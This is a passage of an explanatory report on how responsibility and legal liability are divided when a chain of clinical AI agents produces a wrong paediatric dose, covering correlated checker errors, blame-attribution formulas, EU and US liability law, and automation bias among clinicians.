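A second check is most useful when it fails in different cases from the first. Two copies of one model learned from the same text and have the same tendencies. If the ordering agent treats a weight without a unit as kilograms, a checker built on the same model will probably do so too. For this reason, Eminovic and colleagues chose a checker from a different model family than the agent they used in development. They also cite research finding that language models favour their own output when evaluating it.

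Gemma-4-31B was both one of the six agents and the checker, so it checked its own work in the runs where it was the agent. The researchers tested this problem directly by replacing the checker with Claude Sonnet 5.5, but the result was inconclusive. Gemma's high-severity errors fell by 2.1 points, with an interval from a fall of 10.0 to a rise of 5.9.

Different models can still make the same errors. The six models came from six companies, but with permissions only, all six made a high-severity error in the same three scenarios, and none made one in 21 others. If their errors were independent, all six would be expected to fail together in only about 0.1 of the 48 scenarios, even with each model's error rate doubled to allow for the two versions of most scenarios. They probably failed together because some statements mislead any model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was a much stronger agent than Gemma-4-31B,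 but using it as a checker for two of the agents did not reduce errors further.

Shared errors matter more as a chain grows. The radiology study tested one agent at a time, so the figures below are calculated from invented rates. Each agent makes a serious error in 10% of cases, and an independent checker catches 80% of errors. In the last row, the checker misses half of the errors because it shares the agent's blind spot, and it catches 80% of the rest, or 40% of all errors.

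| Arrangement | Calculation | Cases with an uncaught error, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, no checker | 0.10 | 100 |
| Three agents in sequence, no checker | 1 − 0.90³ | 271 |
| Three agents, each with an independent checker | 1 − 0.98³ | 59 |
| Three agents, each with a checker that shares half its errors | 1 − 0.94³ | 169 |

The calculation assumes that the three agents err independently and that no later agent corrects an earlier agent's error. Under these assumptions, if the agents share half their errors, nearly three times as many get through, even though the hospital has paid for the same number of checks.

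Checkers can also fail together because they receive the same data. A checker from another company could also miss the invented overdose if it saw only the order. Giving the checker access to the health record would therefore help more here than adding a second model.

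## Formulas for dividing responsibility among agents

A search for the decisive error identifies one agent, even when several could have prevented the harm. Researchers have also proposed formulas that give every agent a score. These formulas produce very different scores for the invented wrong dose because they measure different things.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the child gets 600 mg only if three failures coincide:

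- The triage agent passes on a wrong weight.
- The ordering agent does not check the weight.
- The dispensing agent has no adequate check on the dose.

Correcting any one of them would prevent the overdose.

### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, begin with elections. If a candidate wins 6–5, any of the six supporters could have changed the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before any one vote mattered. They define an agent's degree of responsibility as:

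degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on the agent's act. A supporter scores 1 in the 6–5 election and 1/6 in the 11–0 election. An agent whose act was not a cause scores 0.

In the wrong-dose case, k is 0 for all three agents, so each scores 1. The scores add up to 3 rather than 1, so they are not shares of responsibility. A score of 1 means only that the agent could have prevented the overdose without help.

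The scores change if either of two errors is enough to make the dose wrong. In the earlier version, the ordering agent also used 20 mg per kilogram instead of 15, so correcting only the weight or only the rate still left a wrong dose. Suppose also that the ordering agent cannot check the weight. Then k is 1 for each error, so the triage and ordering agents score 1/2 each. The dispensing agent still scores 1, because an adequate check would have stopped the order whichever error had made the dose wrong.

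The triage agent did the same thing in both versions, yet its score halved because another agent also made a mistake. This is reasonable for a measure of causation but awkward for a measure of fault. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the score.

Chockler and Halpern's formula matches some human judgements. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which people assigned responsibility to members of a group that played a counting game. The formula predicted their answers better than a simple test of whether each member's act changed the outcome.

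### Blame and foresight

Degree of responsibility assumes that all the facts are known. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame is the responsibility an agent should expect to bear, given what it believed before it acted. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each marksman believes that all ten are equally likely to have the live bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

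Suppose the ordering agent puts the chance of a wrong weight at 2% and the chance that the later check fails at 10%, independently of the weight. Skipping its own check causes an overdose only if both happen:

blame = 0.02 × 0.10 × 1 = 0.002

More checks make this number smaller for every agent. The table assumes that all agents hold the same beliefs and that every check, including any extra one, fails 10% of the time.

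| Agent and failure | Existing chain | One extra check | Two extra checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage: sends a wrong weight | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Ordering: skips its check | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0.00002 |
| Dispensing: has no adequate check | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0.00002 |

The decline is partly justified, because each working check also makes an overdose less likely. But it gives every developer an excuse to rely on the others, and if they all do, the 10% figure is no longer accurate. The checks may also fail together, just as the agents in the radiology experiment failed on the same three scenarios.

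The degree of blame depends heavily on which beliefs the formula uses. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor whose patient dies because a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor did not know about the danger, so the blame is 0 under the doctor's actual beliefs. A lawyer might argue that the doctor should have known, since the danger was well documented, and should have measured the patient's blood pressure. The blame is high under the beliefs the doctor would then have had.

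The same argument applies to the ordering agent. A weight without a unit is a warning sign, so perhaps it should have put the chance of an error at 30%. It should also have expected the later check to fail, because an adult limit of 1,000 mg cannot catch this kind of error in a small child.

| Beliefs used | Chance of a wrong weight | Chance that the later check fails | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the ordering agent believed | 2% | 10% | 0.002 |
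| What it should have believed | 30% | 100% | 0.30 |
| What investigators know afterwards | 100% | 100% | 1 |

The 30% is invented, but a dispute about blame would largely be about that number. What a language model "believes" is also unclear, since its stated estimate may change with the wording of the question. A hospital would do better to use error rates from its own tests.

### The Shapley value

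Each individual's blame can be close to zero even when the group is at fault. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, describe 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each fisherman expects ten others to overfish, concludes his own restraint would change nothing, and overfishes. The fish die out, and each fisherman's blame is almost zero.

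Friedenberg and Halpern therefore calculate the group's blame first. It depends on how much the members could have reduced the chance of harm by coordinating, and on what coordination would have cost:

group blame = reduction in the chance of harm × (N − extra cost) ÷ N

N, a number larger than any possible cost, sets how much a given cost reduces blame. If the fishermen had no common language, coordination would be very costly and the group's blame would be low. The three firms behind the hospital's agents could have agreed at little cost that every weight must have a unit, so their blame as a group would be high.

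The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, is then used to divide the group's blame. For the wrong dose, the calculation starts with a chain in which every agent acts correctly and adds the failures one at a time. The agent whose failure first produces the overdose receives all the blame for that order, and each agent's Shapley value is its average blame over all six orders.

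| Orders in which the failures are added | Failure that completes the overdose |
|---|---|
| Triage, ordering, dispensing; ordering, triage, dispensing | Dispensing |
| Triage, dispensing, ordering; dispensing, triage, ordering | Ordering |
| Ordering, dispensing, triage; dispensing, ordering, triage | Triage |

Each agent completes the overdose in two of the six orders, so each receives 2 ÷ 6 = 1/3.

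Friedenberg and Halpern argue for the Shapley value because it is the only method that meets three requirements. The shares must add up to the group's blame, renaming the agents must not change their shares, and an agent that contributes more to the blame of every possible group must not receive less.

In the version with the wrong rate, the dispensing agent's failure completes the harm in four of the six orders, and each of the other errors does so in one. The dispensing agent therefore receives 2/3 of the responsibility and the others 1/6 each. Its share is larger because only its check could have stopped both errors. This division is useful for deciding where to add a safeguard, but it seems harsh as a verdict on fault, since the other two agents made the errors.

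#### Measuring shares in a real system

With real agents, an investigator has to estimate the shares from replays. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) keeps some steps of a failed run unchanged, lets the agent redo the others, and counts how often the failure returns. It also shows why testing one step at a time is misleading. If two steps cause a failure only together, each looks fully responsible when the other stays wrong, so their scores add up to about 2. When the agent redoes the other step too, each looks irrelevant. The Shapley value assigns each step half the responsibility.

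A full Shapley calculation tests every combination of agents, which means 8 combinations for three agents and more than a million for twenty. *Causal Agent Replay* reduces the work by sampling orders of the agents at random. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that published experiments with Shapley methods had not gone beyond about 1,000 agents, and it proposes a variant for much larger systems.

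#### When a better agent receives more blame

The Shapley value can also increase an agent's blame when the agent improves, as Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) show in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*. They study agents that make a series of decisions together, and measure blame by how far the group falls short of the best possible result.

In an invented example, the triage agent always sends weights in pounds without stating the unit, and the ordering agent treats them as kilograms and gets every dose wrong. The ordering agent then switches to its only other method, a crude correction that gets 20% of the doses right but would get every dose wrong if the triage agent sent kilograms.

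| | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Doses right | 0% | 20% |
| Possible gain from changing only the ordering agent | 20 points | 0 |
| Possible gain from changing only the triage agent | 100 points | 0 |
| Possible gain from changing both | 100 points | 80 points |
| Ordering agent's share of the blame | (20 + 0) ÷ 2 = 10 points | (0 + 80) ÷ 2 = 40 points |

More children get the right dose, but the ordering agent's blame has quadrupled because repairing the triage agent would now work only if the ordering agent's new method also changed. A developer rewarded for low blame would have a reason to leave out the correction.

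Triantafyllou and colleagues find no method of dividing blame that satisfies every property they want. Scoring each agent by how much it alone could have improved the outcome avoids penalizing agents for getting better, but it can assign more blame in total than there is harm. Their own method also avoids this penalty, but it leaves part of the blame unassigned.

One proposed rule is that an agent should not receive more blame merely because the investigator lacks information. Suppose a log does not show whether the triage agent sent a unit. If the triage agent did not send one, each of the three agents has a 1/3 share of the blame. If it did and the ordering agent ignored it, the triage agent's share is 0 and the other two have 1/2 each. Giving each agent the lower of its two possible shares leaves the triage agent with 0 and the others with 1/3 each, so 1/3 of the blame is unassigned. This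 is fair to the agents, but a firm could benefit from keeping a poor log.

### Accountability weights

In *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, Sun (2026) calculates each agent's share of responsibility from the authority it passes on. A delegation degree of 0 means the recipient can only recommend, and 1 means it acts without review. An agent's accountability weight is the authority that reaches it multiplied by the fraction it keeps, and the last agent keeps everything it receives.

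Suppose a physician passes 0.9 of the authority to the triage agent, which passes on 0.8 of what it received, and the ordering agent passes on 0.5:

- Triage agent: 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.18
- Ordering agent: 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.36
- Dispensing agent: 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36

Sun claims to prove that the weights always add up to 1, but these weights add up to 0.9. The proof correctly cancels most of the terms, but the remainder is the first delegation degree, not 1. An appendix addresses the problem for a chain with a single agent by defining that agent's weight as 1, but repeats the error for longer chains.

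The missing 0.1 is the authority that the physician kept, and adding it fixes the formula by bringing the total to 1. The omission matters for accountability because the physician is the only person in the chain. Setting a single agent's weight to 1 also leaves no share for the person who delegated the task.

Sun also derives an upper limit on any one agent's weight. For a chain of three whose highest delegation degree is 0.9, the limit is 1 − (1 − 0.9)³ = 0.999. The largest weight in this chain is only 0.36, so the limit is correct but nearly useless. The limit also rises towards 1 as the chain grows, so it cannot show how thinly a long chain spreads accountability, although Sun presents it that way.

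The paper describes planned tests on medical, financial and educational data but reports no results yet. A hospital would also struggle to justify the inputs, since it isn't obvious what it would mean for a triage agent to pass on 80% of its authority rather than 70%.

### Who had a duty to check

| Measure | Triage | Ordering | Dispensing | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 | 1 | Causation: how close the agent's act was to making the difference |
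| Degree of blame, from the agents' own beliefs | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.002 | Foresight: how much responsibility the agent could expect |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Causation, divided so that the shares add up to the whole |
| Accountability weight | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.36 | Control: how much authority the agent kept |

None of these measures considers whether someone had a duty to check. A passing clinician who could have glanced at the screen and stopped the order would also have a degree of responsibility of 1, whether or not checking orders was part of their job. The accountability weights depend only on authority, so they would be the same if the triage agent had sent "40 pounds" and the ordering agent had ignored the unit.

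*Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (Naumov, 2018) adds the condition that an agent is to blame only if it knew how to prevent the outcome. This excludes an agent that could have prevented the outcome but could not have known which action would work. It does not excuse the dispensing agent, because refusing every order is certain to prevent an overdose. To avoid blaming that agent for not refusing every order, a formula must also count the cost of refusing, as Friedenberg and Halpern's does.

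The closest approach to a duty is in Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, which applies degree of responsibility to a plan that assigns each task to a particular agent. The formula then explains why the team did not carry out its plan, rather than why the child was harmed. Suppose the hospital's plan contains these tasks:

1. The triage agent sends the weight with its unit.
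2. The ordering agent confirms the unit.
3. Hospital staff give the dispensing agent access to the health record.
4. The dispensing agent compares the dose with the weight in the record.

Nobody did any of the tasks, but the dispensing agent could not do its task without access to the record. If it would have done the task with access, the plan failed because of the first three omissions. The triage agent, the ordering agent and the staff each score 1/3, and the dispensing agent scores 0. If the plan had not required the ordering agent to confirm the unit, that agent would also score 0, and the triage agent and the staff would score 1/2 each.

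These scores fit ordinary ideas of fault better than the others do, and they include the people who set up the chain. But each agent's duty comes entirely from the plan. Chen and colleagues label failed runs using a rule that holds a verifier responsible for an error it had the job of catching, and this rule also requires someone to have assigned that job. A hospital that wants a usable answer after an accident therefore has to write down beforehand which agent checks what.

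### Whether software can be accountable

A more basic objection is that an agent cannot be accountable, whatever responsibility score it receives. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe accountability as justifying one's decisions and facing consequences for them. A language model can write a justification, but it has no money, licence or reputation of its own to lose. Assigning it a third of the responsibility could do harm if the firm that built it then refuses to answer for that third.

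The objection is sound, especially for Sun's term "accountability weight", since the weight measures control. But the scores can still guide repairs without anyone holding the software to account. Alechina and colleagues suggest using them to reassign tasks and to decide which agents to investigate first. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists uses for such scores: diagnosing failures, comparing workflows and removing agents that contribute little. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes turning Shapley shares into training signals, so that a model learns from its own part in a group's result.

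A developer choosing among repairs has to consider the price and side effects of each one as well as the agents' shares of responsibility. The three agents in the wrong-dose case have equal Shapley values, but requiring a unit in the triage agent's messages would probably cost much less than connecting the dispensing agent to the health record.

The scores could also help divide a cost among the firms behind the agents, since firms can pay and explain themselves. Friedenberg and Halpern cite work by Ferey and Dehez that applied the Shapley value to court cases in which each party's act affected how much damage the next party caused. The results agreed well with some earlier rulings, though courts also consider matters the formula omits.

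Even then, the answer depends on who counts as a participant. Suppose one firm built the triage and ordering agents and another built the dispensing agent. The first firm's share is 2/3 if the formula counts agents, but 1/2 if it counts firms, because the overdose needed a failure by both firms. If the hospital also counts, because it chose the adult limit, each of the three organisations has a 1/3 share. The firms and the hospital would have to agree on the participants before an accident, since afterwards each would prefer the count that gives it the smallest share.

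## Who is liable: clinician, hospital or developer

A court hearing a claim about the 600 mg dose would ask whether a product was defective and whether anyone had been careless, not calculate a Shapley value. The contracts between the firms and the hospital would then help determine who ultimately pays.

To apply the law to the invented case, suppose three vendors supplied the agents and a doctor approved the order before the medicine was released. The doctor's screen showed "paracetamol 600 mg" and "weight 40". Suppose also that the overdose injured the child and the parents claim 90,000 euros or dollars. If the child had not been harmed, the parents would have little to claim.

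The parents can't sue the agents, because AI has no legal personality under the law of England and Wales. According to Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare*, this has been confirmed by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group chaired by one of England's most senior judges. The same is true in practice in the EU and the US. That leaves the doctor, the hospital and the three vendors as possible defendants.

### Software as a product in the EU

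Under the EU's old 1985 product liability directive, it was uncertain whether software on its own counted as a product. The EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) establishes that it does. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* reproduces the passage that names AI systems among the software covered. According to a chart from IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, the directive also covers software as a service, but not free and open-source software supplied on a non-commercial basis.

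The liability is "no-fault", so the parents don't have to prove that the vendor was careless. They have to prove that the software was defective, that the child was injured and that the defect caused the injury.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* states that the new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after that date. An agent that the hospital installed in the summer of 2026 would therefore stay under the old rules, although a substantial update later could bring it under the new ones. Depending on when their agents were installed or updated, the three vendors could face different rules for the same dose.

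Under the new directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must also consider how other products that connect to it can foreseeably affect it. For the three agents, the arguments might run like this:

- **Triage agent:** A summary that drops the unit of a weight is probably defective, since anyone who calculates a dose needs the unit.
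- **Ordering agent:** Its vendor would say that the number it received was wrong. But the agent's purpose is to act on other systems' summaries, and an incomplete summary is foreseeable.
- **Dispensing agent:** Its vendor has the best defence, because the hospital's pharmacy chose the adult limit. The parents could answer that a system sold to hospitals should not release medicine to a patient whose age it doesn't know.

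Under the directive, component manufacturers and providers of related services can also be liable, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*. If the whole chain of agents counts as one product, each agent is a component, and its maker can escape liability by showing that the defect lies in the design of the chain.

That defence could shift liability back to the hospital. The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes an organisation that develops a product for its own use. A hospital that wrote the software connecting the three agents is arguably a manufacturer, so it could be liable for the chain even if it was not careless. A hospital that bought the whole chain from one supplier would be less likely to face this liability.

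### Joint liability and the burden of proof

When several businesses are liable for the same damage under the directive, they are jointly and severally liable, so the injured person can collect the full amount from any one of them. If all three vendors are liable, the parents can claim the whole €90,000 from the triage vendor, which then has to recover what it can from the other two. The Shapley value for this case gives equal shares of €30,000. If the dispensing vendor has gone bankrupt, the other two might bear €45,000 each, but the parents still receive €90,000. They would get only €60,000 if each vendor owed only its own share.

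The doctor's signature does not reduce what a vendor owes the parents either. Under the directive, a business stays fully liable when its defective product and someone else's act together cause the damage. The vendor can try to recover part of the money from the hospital or the doctor under national law, but it bears the risk of that second dispute.

The parents would struggle to explain how three language models produced a dose, and the directive makes this easier in two ways. If they present enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order a vendor to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must also presume certain points in the parents' favour, unless the vendor disproves them:

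| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The vendor fails to disclose the relevant evidence it holds | The product was defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective and the injury is typical of that defect | The defect caused the injury |
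| Proof is excessively difficult for technical reasons, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The first of these presumptions gives firms a reason to produce their logs, because a firm that withholds its log from a court is worse off. Under the blame formula that gives every agent the benefit of the doubt, a firm could instead gain from a gap in the record. However, a vendor has to disclose only the records it has, so if it never recorded the message "weight 40", the parents would have to rely on another presumption, probably the last one.

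The directive does not make doctors liable, because medical care is a service. Claims against a doctor, or against a hospital for poor care, depend on national law, which usually requires proof of negligence. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on such claims involving AI but withdrew it in 2025.

### Logs, oversight and suppliers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act is a safety law and does not itself compensate anyone. But it determines what evidence will exist, and a breach of it could help the parents prove a defect or carelessness.

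The provider of an AI system that the Act classes as high-risk must build in automatic logging and make human oversight possible. The deployer, here the hospital, has its own duties under Article 26. As Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) summarises them, the hospital must follow the provider's instructions, give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

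Under the new product liability directive, the parents have three years to sue from when they learn of the damage, the defect and who is liable. A hospital that kept logs for only the six-month minimum could have deleted the message "weight 40" before the family found a lawyer. Rules on medical records may require hospitals to keep some of this data for longer, but a message between two agents may not count as part of a patient's record.

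The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components or tools to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. If the hospital counts as the provider of the assembled chain, it would need such an agreement with each of the three vendors, which would be a natural place to require a unit with every weight.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the EU had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists directly, such as triaging emergency patients. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. An emergency triage agent might therefore have to comply eight months before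 the ordering agent that relies on it.

The classification is unsettled. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that the Commission has consulted on guidelines for it, and that MedTech Europe, an industry association, fears legal uncertainty for devices that combine fixed rules with AI. A dispensing agent with a preset dose limit could be such a device. Product liability will apply for one to two years before the duty to keep logs takes effect, and claimants would want to see those logs.

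### Malpractice, hospital and product claims in the US

The US has no federal equivalent of the EU's directive, so the parents' claims would depend mainly on state law. They would probably combine several:

| Defendant | Claim | What the parents would argue | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Malpractice | A reasonably careful doctor would have noticed the missing unit | The screen looked normal and the software had checked the dose |
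| Hospital | Responsibility for its employees | The doctor was acting for the hospital | The doctor was an independent contractor |
| Hospital | Its own negligence | It connected the agents without testing them and set an adult limit where children are treated | It relied on the vendors' assurances |
| Vendors | Product liability | The design was unsafe or the warnings inadequate | Software is not a product, or the doctor should have caught the error |

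Vendors have some legal support for disputing liability. US courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In many states, the maker of a drug or medical device meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. A vendor that had told doctors to check every patient weight could claim the same protection, and the doctor's approval would then help its case.

In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, says that health care providers remain the liable party in most US states when an AI tool harms a patient. *AI liability*, an opinion article in Becker's Hospital Review, describes the US position as inconsistent, with developers, clinicians or health systems held liable in different cases. It also cites a World Health Organization survey from November 2025 in which only four countries in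 the European region reported having liability standards for AI errors.

Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) points out that the standard of care may also come to include the use of AI. A doctor could then face a claim for ignoring a correct recommendation as well as for following a wrong one.

### California's law on the autonomy defence

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. The wording is broad enough to cover the vendors, the hospital and the doctor.

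In the invented case, AB 316 would bar the ordering agent's vendor from arguing in its defence that the agent decided on its own to treat 40 as kilograms. The vendor could still argue that it did not cause the injury, that it could not have foreseen a weight without a unit, or that someone else was more at fault. The parents would still have to prove negligence or a defect. AB 316 prevents every defendant from blaming the software, but it doesn't help a court choose among the five of them.

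That choice affects how much each defendant pays. In a California negligence case, any defendant at fault may have to pay all of the economic losses, such as medical bills, but pays for pain and suffering only in proportion to its share of the fault. Suppose the $90,000 consists of $60,000 in bills and $30,000 for pain, and the jury assigns the hospital 30% of the fault. The parents could collect up to $60,000 + 0.30 × $30,000 = $69,000 from the hospital and would have to pursue the others for the remaining $21,000.

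### How contracts shift the loss

A judgment determines what the parents receive, but the contracts between the firms and the hospital can then move the loss to someone else. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) examines how AI companies write such terms, comparing 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools as they stood in February 2026.

The nine providers grant users rights in what the tool produces, or leave those rights with them, and make them responsible for checking it. They differ in how much further they go:

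- OpenAI's terms tell users to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate.
- Anthropic's consumer terms cap its total liability at $100 or the amount the customer paid, whichever is greater.
- Replit and Cursor require users to cover certain losses or claims that arise from their use of the service.
- OpenAI offers some business customers protection against claims over output, but not if they switched off or ignored the relevant safety features.

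Suppose a court orders the hospital to pay the parents $90,000, and the ordering vendor's contract with the hospital contains the $100 cap. If the hospital had paid the vendor less than $100, it could recover $100 and would bear the other $89,900. Under a clause like Replit's, the hospital might also have to pay the vendor's own losses. A hospital has lawyers and buying power, so it would probably negotiate better terms than a programmer who clicks "accept". But the ordering vendor may have built its agent on another company's language model, under terms that make the vendor responsible for the output.

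The parents signed none of these contracts. The EU directive forbids a business to limit its liability to an injured person by contract, and a US court would not normally apply a cap to someone who never agreed to it. Patients in the US who accept the terms themselves, as Doctronic's users in Utah did, are in a weaker position.

Treude mainly criticises the terms for treating whatever an agent does as the user's own use of a tool. This is reasonable when a programmer reads each suggestion before accepting it, but harder to defend when an agent carries out many steps between human decisions. The terms also move the loss towards the user, whereas the proposed liability firebreak would stop it at a company that has agreed to bear it.

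### The American Medical Association's test

The American Medical Association's *AMA: AI Usage Among Doctors Doubles* (2026) reports that 81% of the US physicians it surveyed use AI in their work, up from 38% in 2023. The respondents ranked clear liability frameworks highest among regulatory measures that would increase their trust in AI.

On 13 October 2026, the American Medical Association published a framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, the framework calls for accountability to be based on each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks, and ability to prevent or reduce harm. The table applies these criteria to the invented dose.

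| Participant | Authority | Control over what went wrong | Knowledge of the risk | Ability to prevent the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage vendor | None over treatment | Designed the summary | Should know that a summary can lose a unit | High: require a unit |
| Ordering vendor | Its agent drafts orders | Decided how the agent reads a bare number | Should expect incomplete summaries | High: make the agent ask |
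| Dispensing vendor | Its agent can refuse an order | Decided which checks to offer | May not know that children are treated | Medium: require an age |
| Hospital | Chose the agents and switched them on | Connected them and set the adult limit | Knows its patients | High: test the chain, give access to the record |
| Doctor | Can approve or reject the order | None over the software | Only what the screen shows | Low, unless the doctor can see the child or the record |

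The doctor has the clearest formal authority over this order but little of the other three factors. The framework would therefore put most of the responsibility on the hospital and the vendors, which seems right for this case. But it does not weight the four factors, so a vendor could stress authority while a doctor stressed control. A court or a contract would still have to settle the dispute.

*Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) describes a second framework from the American Medical Association, dated 29 October, on how to divide responsibility when clinical AI fails. On 9 November, the association's House of Delegates adopted a policy that puts liability for a defective clinical AI product on the vendor, manufacturer or distributor instead of the physician, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The association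 will also seek laws to protect physicians who decline to use an AI tool or to follow its advice. An earlier set of principles, quoted in Nashville Medical News' *AMA advances new principles to put AI into practice*, would make anyone who requires the use of AI, often the hospital, take on all applicable liability.

This is the position of a body that represents physicians, and it is not law. It also leaves open who is liable when the product worked as designed and the doctor approved its output carelessly.

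### The dispute over who controls the agents

Control matters in the association's test, and Anderson described a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies over who will control the agents and be responsible for them. Hospitals worry that an agent could act outside their protected systems and expose patients' private information. They are also deeply concerned about high-risk uses, where clinicians may not know why an agent made a decision.

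Control is split between the developer, which can change the model in ways the hospital can't inspect, and the hospital, which decides what the agent can access and which limits apply. In the invented case, the hospital could have blocked the dose without understanding the model, by rejecting any weight without a unit. To keep a developer's update from making the triage agent drop units more often, it would have needed a contract that gave it notice of updates and time to test them.

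Anderson expects technology companies to accept some shared liability as agents become more autonomous, and sees Doctronic's malpractice insurance as an early sign of this. But the insurance was one company's choice under a special agreement with a state, so it is weak evidence of what a large model developer would accept.

### Liability sinks

A liability sink is a person who takes the blame for an AI system's errors without having a fair chance to detect them. *Pharmacists could become AI 'liability sinks', warns Pharmacists' Defence Association* (Bone, 2026) reports that Mark DasGupta, a director of the association, used the term for pharmacists at a trade show in Birmingham on 11 October. He was discussing the idea of a "professional in the loop" while AI regulation is still at an early stage.

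The Medical Protection Society, which defends UK doctors accused of malpractice, made a similar argument in June. Arab 48's *بريطانيا* (2026), a report in Arabic, describes the society's example, in which an AI system wrongly recommends a higher dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, and the patient bleeds so severely that they need surgery and intensive care. The society argues that current UK law allows the doctor to be held fully responsible even when the error came from the AI. It wants the government to treat AI systems as products under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, so that developers can share the liability.

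Both organisations would benefit if claims moved from their members to technology companies, but their argument does not depend on this. Like the nurse at UCSF, a pharmacist who sees only the order and a check that raised no concern can hardly detect the error, but could lose a licence over it.

### The case for a named approver

There are still good reasons to require a person's name on the order. The KevinMD opinion article *AI in clinical documentation* (2026) points out that an AI system cannot hold a licence, carry malpractice insurance or testify in court. A doctor can do all three, so the family has someone to question and, in many cases, an insurer to pay them. Someone who must sign the order also has a personal reason to check it.

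A person may also have information that no agent received. A doctor at the bedside would probably notice that an 18 kg child does not weigh the 40 kg shown on the screen. This benefit is lost if the doctor approves orders from an office and sees only the screen.

US lawmakers and regulators are mostly building on the idea that clinicians should oversee AI. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) describes a new California law, due to take effect in January 2027, that requires health facilities to ensure clinicians keep their independent judgement when using clinical AI tools. The Federation of State Medical Boards is drafting recommendations on systems that diagnose or prescribe with little or no direct supervision, and its leaders have previously argued that physicians should stay accountable for their use of AI. KFF also reports polling in which more adults were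 open to AI in health care if a human made the final review.

KevinMD's article nevertheless warns that clicking "sign" is not the same as being the author. A signature protects the patient only if the signer would catch the error, and experiments have measured how often people catch such errors.

### Automation bias in numbers

Automation bias is undue reliance on a machine's advice. To test for it, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). The table shows how often the radiologists gave the right assessment.

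| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped in reading mammograms, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time after a bad suggestion. Suppose a hospital's chain of agents produces 20 wrong doses in 1,000 orders, and the doctors who review the orders catch errors at the same rates. The most experienced doctors would stop about nine and the least experienced about four, so between 11 and 16 wrong doses would reach patients with a doctor's approval. These figures are rough because checking a dose is a different task from reading a mammogram.

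Two older experiments are closer to prescribing. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell and colleagues had 120 medical students prescribe for invented patients. In the simplest scenarios, correct computer advice reduced the prescribing errors they missed by 38.3% compared with no advice, but incorrect advice increased them by 33.3%. More experience might have helped the students, though the mammography results suggest it would not have removed the effect.

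Goddard and colleagues, in *Automation bias: Empirical results assessing influencing factors* (2014), gave 26 British general practitioners 20 prescribing scenarios. The doctors first decided alone and then saw computer advice, which was right 70% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3%, but in 5.2% of all cases they abandoned a right answer for a wrong one. If they did this only after wrong advice, they did it in about one in six of those cases (5.2 ÷ 30).

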